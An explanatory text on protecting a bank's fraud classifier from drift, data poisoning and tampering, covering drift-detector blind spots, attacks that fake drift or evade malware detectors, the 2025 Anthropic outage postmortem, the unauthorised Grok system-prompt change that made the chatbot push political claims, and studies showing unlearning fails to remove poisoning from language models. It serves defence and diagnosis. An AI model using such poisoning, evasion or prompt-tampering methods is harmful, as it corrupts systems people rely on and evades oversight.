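Suppose gift card purchases used to make up 3% of a bank's payments every day, but now make up 21% on Saturdays and none on other days. If the bank handles the same number of payments each day, the weekly average is still 3%, so a test run once a week on the whole week's payments does not detect the change.

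The blind spot depends on how the detector chooses its windows. A detector that compares two adjacent windows of equal length misses any pattern that repeats once per window. A detector with a fixed reference window misses such a pattern only if the pattern also has the same average as the reference. A detector whose reference window keeps growing has a much smaller blind spot, since it misses only changes that were over before monitoring began.

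In an experiment with artificial data, a detector with adjacent windows of 100 records and one with a fixed reference of 100 records both missed a repeating pattern. Lengthening the fixed reference to 150 records exposed the pattern in at least 90% of runs. Using several detectors therefore helps, because a change has to escape all of them. The proof assumes unlimited data, with which adjacent windows would detect even a 1% weekly shift. In practice, detectors also miss changes below a minimum size, as the boiling frog shows.

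Operators can use a detector's blind spot to ignore harmless changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by detecting drift in its pressure readings. With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, when people use water differently, but with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak. The bank could use one-week windows to ignore its customers' weekend habits, but it would then need another test to catch a fraudster who is active only on Saturdays.

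### Attacks on the drift detector itself

Korycki and Krawczyk describe how some systems respond to drift automatically. At the first warning, the system starts saving recent records. If the drift continues, it trains a new classifier on those records and discards the old one. An attacker who can fake drift can therefore make the system throw away a good classifier and learn from false data. False records can also delay the response to a real change.

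Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors can't distinguish real drift from faked drift. Many track the classifier's error rate, which rises in both cases. Korycki and Krawczyk instead trained a neural network to compress and rebuild the data, so that records it rebuilds badly suggest drift, and designed it to limit the influence of corrupted records. They report that it remained robust in their experiments. The bank retrains every Friday anyway, so an attacker would gain little by faking drift. The danger would be greater if an alarm could trigger an emergency retraining that skipped the usual label checks.

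*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most detectors treat drift as unrelated to the classifier in use, whereas an attacker's changes depend on that classifier. The bank could therefore check for a cluster of payments just below the score at which it blocks them. A fraudster probing the classifier might leave such a cluster, but the effects of a unit error would not depend on the blocking score.

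Drift detectors can also make attacks harder. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system that pairs a malware classifier with a drift detector. Human analysts inspect the 500 files that the detector ranks as most unusual. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the detector does not rank it among those 500.

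Against one detector, larger changes to the malicious files eventually lowered the attack's overall success. The changes helped fool the classifier but also made the files look unlike anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned training examples could reduce the attack's success in a similar way. With a second detector, some attacks that used large changes did better than more carefully targeted ones. The benefit depends on the detector, so the bank would have to test its own combination.

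### Ordinary drift that helps attackers

Even if the explanation is innocent, the bank may still be at risk, because drift can weaken a system's resistance to attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) used Android apps from 2008 to 2020 to train malware classifiers on one year's apps and test them on apps from later years, both unaltered and with deliberately altered features. Accuracy fell on both as the gap between training and testing grew.

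When the classifiers used declared features, such as the permissions that apps request, their accuracy on altered apps was about ten percentage points lower in later years than in the year of training. Retraining on all earlier data reduced this loss to 3.6 points in one dataset and 1.4 in another. When they used features recorded while the apps were running, the same retraining increased the loss from 18.0 to 22.7 points in one dataset and from 16.9 to 18.7 in the other.

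Part of this loss is ordinary inaccuracy, since a classifier that misjudges an unaltered app may misjudge the altered version too. In several tests, but not all, accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones. The study also altered only the numbers that describe each app and did not build working apps from them. It shows an association between drift and vulnerability, but the cause is uncertain. Still, if the bank's classifier has drifted, the bank should repeat its attack tests as well as its accuracy tests.

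### Finding the cause

To diagnose a failure, the bank has to find out what produced the bad data and whether anyone intended it. Experiments can often identify the cause. If the bank reruns Monday's labelling script on a copy of the data and the same 400 labels flip, the script is the cause. The bank still has to find out who last changed the script and why.

Several other clues are more informative than speed:

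| Question | Suggests an accident | Suggests an attack | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records changed? | Everything from one branch, terminal or file | Records whose change benefits somebody | A faulty script may happen to affect only gift cards |
| What else changed at that time? | A software release or new supplier | Nothing that staff know of | An attacker may wait for a release |
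| Which account made the change? | A scheduled job doing its usual work | An account acting outside its role | An intruder may use the job's account |
| Can the bank reproduce it? | Yes, by rerunning the same process | No normal process produces it | Some hardware and software faults are intermittent |

Two incidents from 2025 show how differently companies can establish a cause.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

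In August 2025 users began to complain that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September |
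| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers, and obvious errors in code | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The system sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

Each fault began abruptly with a change to software or settings, and none was an attack, so NSA's rule would have misclassified them as attacks. From outside, however, the decline looked gradual and patchy. The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Some users had repeated trouble because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server, while others saw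 nothing unusual.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

The evidence is strongest for the compiler bug. The compiler translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips, where a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results. Engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on those chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They also found that a workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

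The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, Anthropic relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. According to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

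### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people had asked about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC got similar replies when it tested Grok.

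xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) reports that the person was an xAI employee. In its statement, which IT-Online quotes, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

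This account explains the symptoms well, since a system prompt applies to every conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change, and the replies stopped within hours. But heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI didn't explain how the person had obtained such access or why nobody noticed at first. xAI's statement gave no motive and included no log that outsiders could check. Engadget notes that an xAI co-founder had blamed an earlier unapproved prompt change, in February, on a rogue employee.

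xAI gave better evidence for a different failure two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update that had accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Its engineers used *ablation*, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour, and published three of the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

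Ablation can show which words caused the replies, but not whether somebody restored them on purpose. A complete public history of the prompts might have helped outsiders check. But the software developer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from xAI's published history, and noted that xAI was updating that history by hand.

Both companies had reasons to prefer their own explanations. Anthropic used its report to deny that it lowers quality when demand is high, and blaming one employee spared xAI harder questions about its supervision. Anthropic's account is more convincing about the cause because it describes a technical fault that the compiler's engineers could examine, and because Anthropic admits what it couldn't reproduce. Accepting xAI's May account requires much more trust in the company, particularly for the claim that the change was unauthorised.

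### Recovering in the right order

When the bank discovers its 400 flipped labels, it should preserve the evidence, contain the damage, trace where the bad data went, restore a known good version, repair or retrain, and then test again. It can do all this before it knows whether anyone acted deliberately.

The bank should preserve the evidence first, because later steps destroy it. Restoring an old label file, for example, overwrites the flipped labels. The bank should copy the labels, logs, scripts, weights and recent scores, hash the copies, and store them where the suspected accounts have no write access. In the Grok case, somebody deleted many of the chatbot's replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Investigators would want copies of those replies, even though removing offensive posts is understandable.

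Preserving evidence must be quick. If the faulty classifier is costing the bank $2,000 an hour, a two-hour full copy allows another $4,000 in fraud, while a five-minute snapshot allows about $170. The bank should take the snapshot and then contain the damage. It can stop Friday's retraining, suspend the accounts that wrote the labels, and send gift-card payments to human reviewers.

The bank's staff can then use the provenance log to find the account or script that changed the labels and check everything else it changed. They can also list every version of the classifier that learned from those labels. The changes may also affect the test set and other models that used the same records, such as one for credit scoring.

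To choose a version to restore, the bank needs the date of the first bad record, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. If a contractor falsified 20 labels a week for 20 weeks, last week's classifier learned from 380 of them. The last clean version is 20 weeks old and may miss newer kinds of fraud, but it could serve for a few days with extra human review. The bank also has to restore the blocking threshold and training script that were used with that version, because an old classifier may behave differently with new settings.

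Next, the bank should close the route the bad labels came through, or the next batch may contain more. It then corrects or removes the bad labels and retrains the model. If it can't tell which of the contractor's labels are false, it can leave them all out, as long as it checks which kinds of payment this removes from the training data.

Retesting should cover ordinary accuracy, resistance to attack and the particular failure that occurred, which the bank can test with its separate set of 300 gift-card frauds. The bank should then make the test for that failure permanent. Anthropic did something similar when it added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

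### Whether unlearning removes poison

The bank can afford to retrain its classifier from scratch, but the supplier of the assistant's language model might have to spend millions of dollars to do the same. *Machine unlearning* is meant to be a cheaper repair that changes a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

One way to remove the effect of bad records exactly is to train many models on separate parts of the data, as in Levine and Feizi's voting method, and retrain only the models that used those records. This is as impractical for large language models as the voting method itself.

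Approximate methods instead adjust the finished model, for example by training it to get the bad records wrong. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models. On both, the methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a generous amount of computation. Some of the same methods had done well in privacy tests, where the aim is to hide whether a model saw a particular record. A supplier's good results on such tests are therefore poor evidence that it can remove poison.

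Unlearning also requires someone to identify the bad records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) found that most methods, including retraining from scratch without the identified records, work only if investigators have found most of the manipulated data. If the bank finds 300 of 400 false labels, even perfect unlearning of those 300 would leave the other 100, and the bank's own test showed that 100 were enough to hide gift-card fraud.
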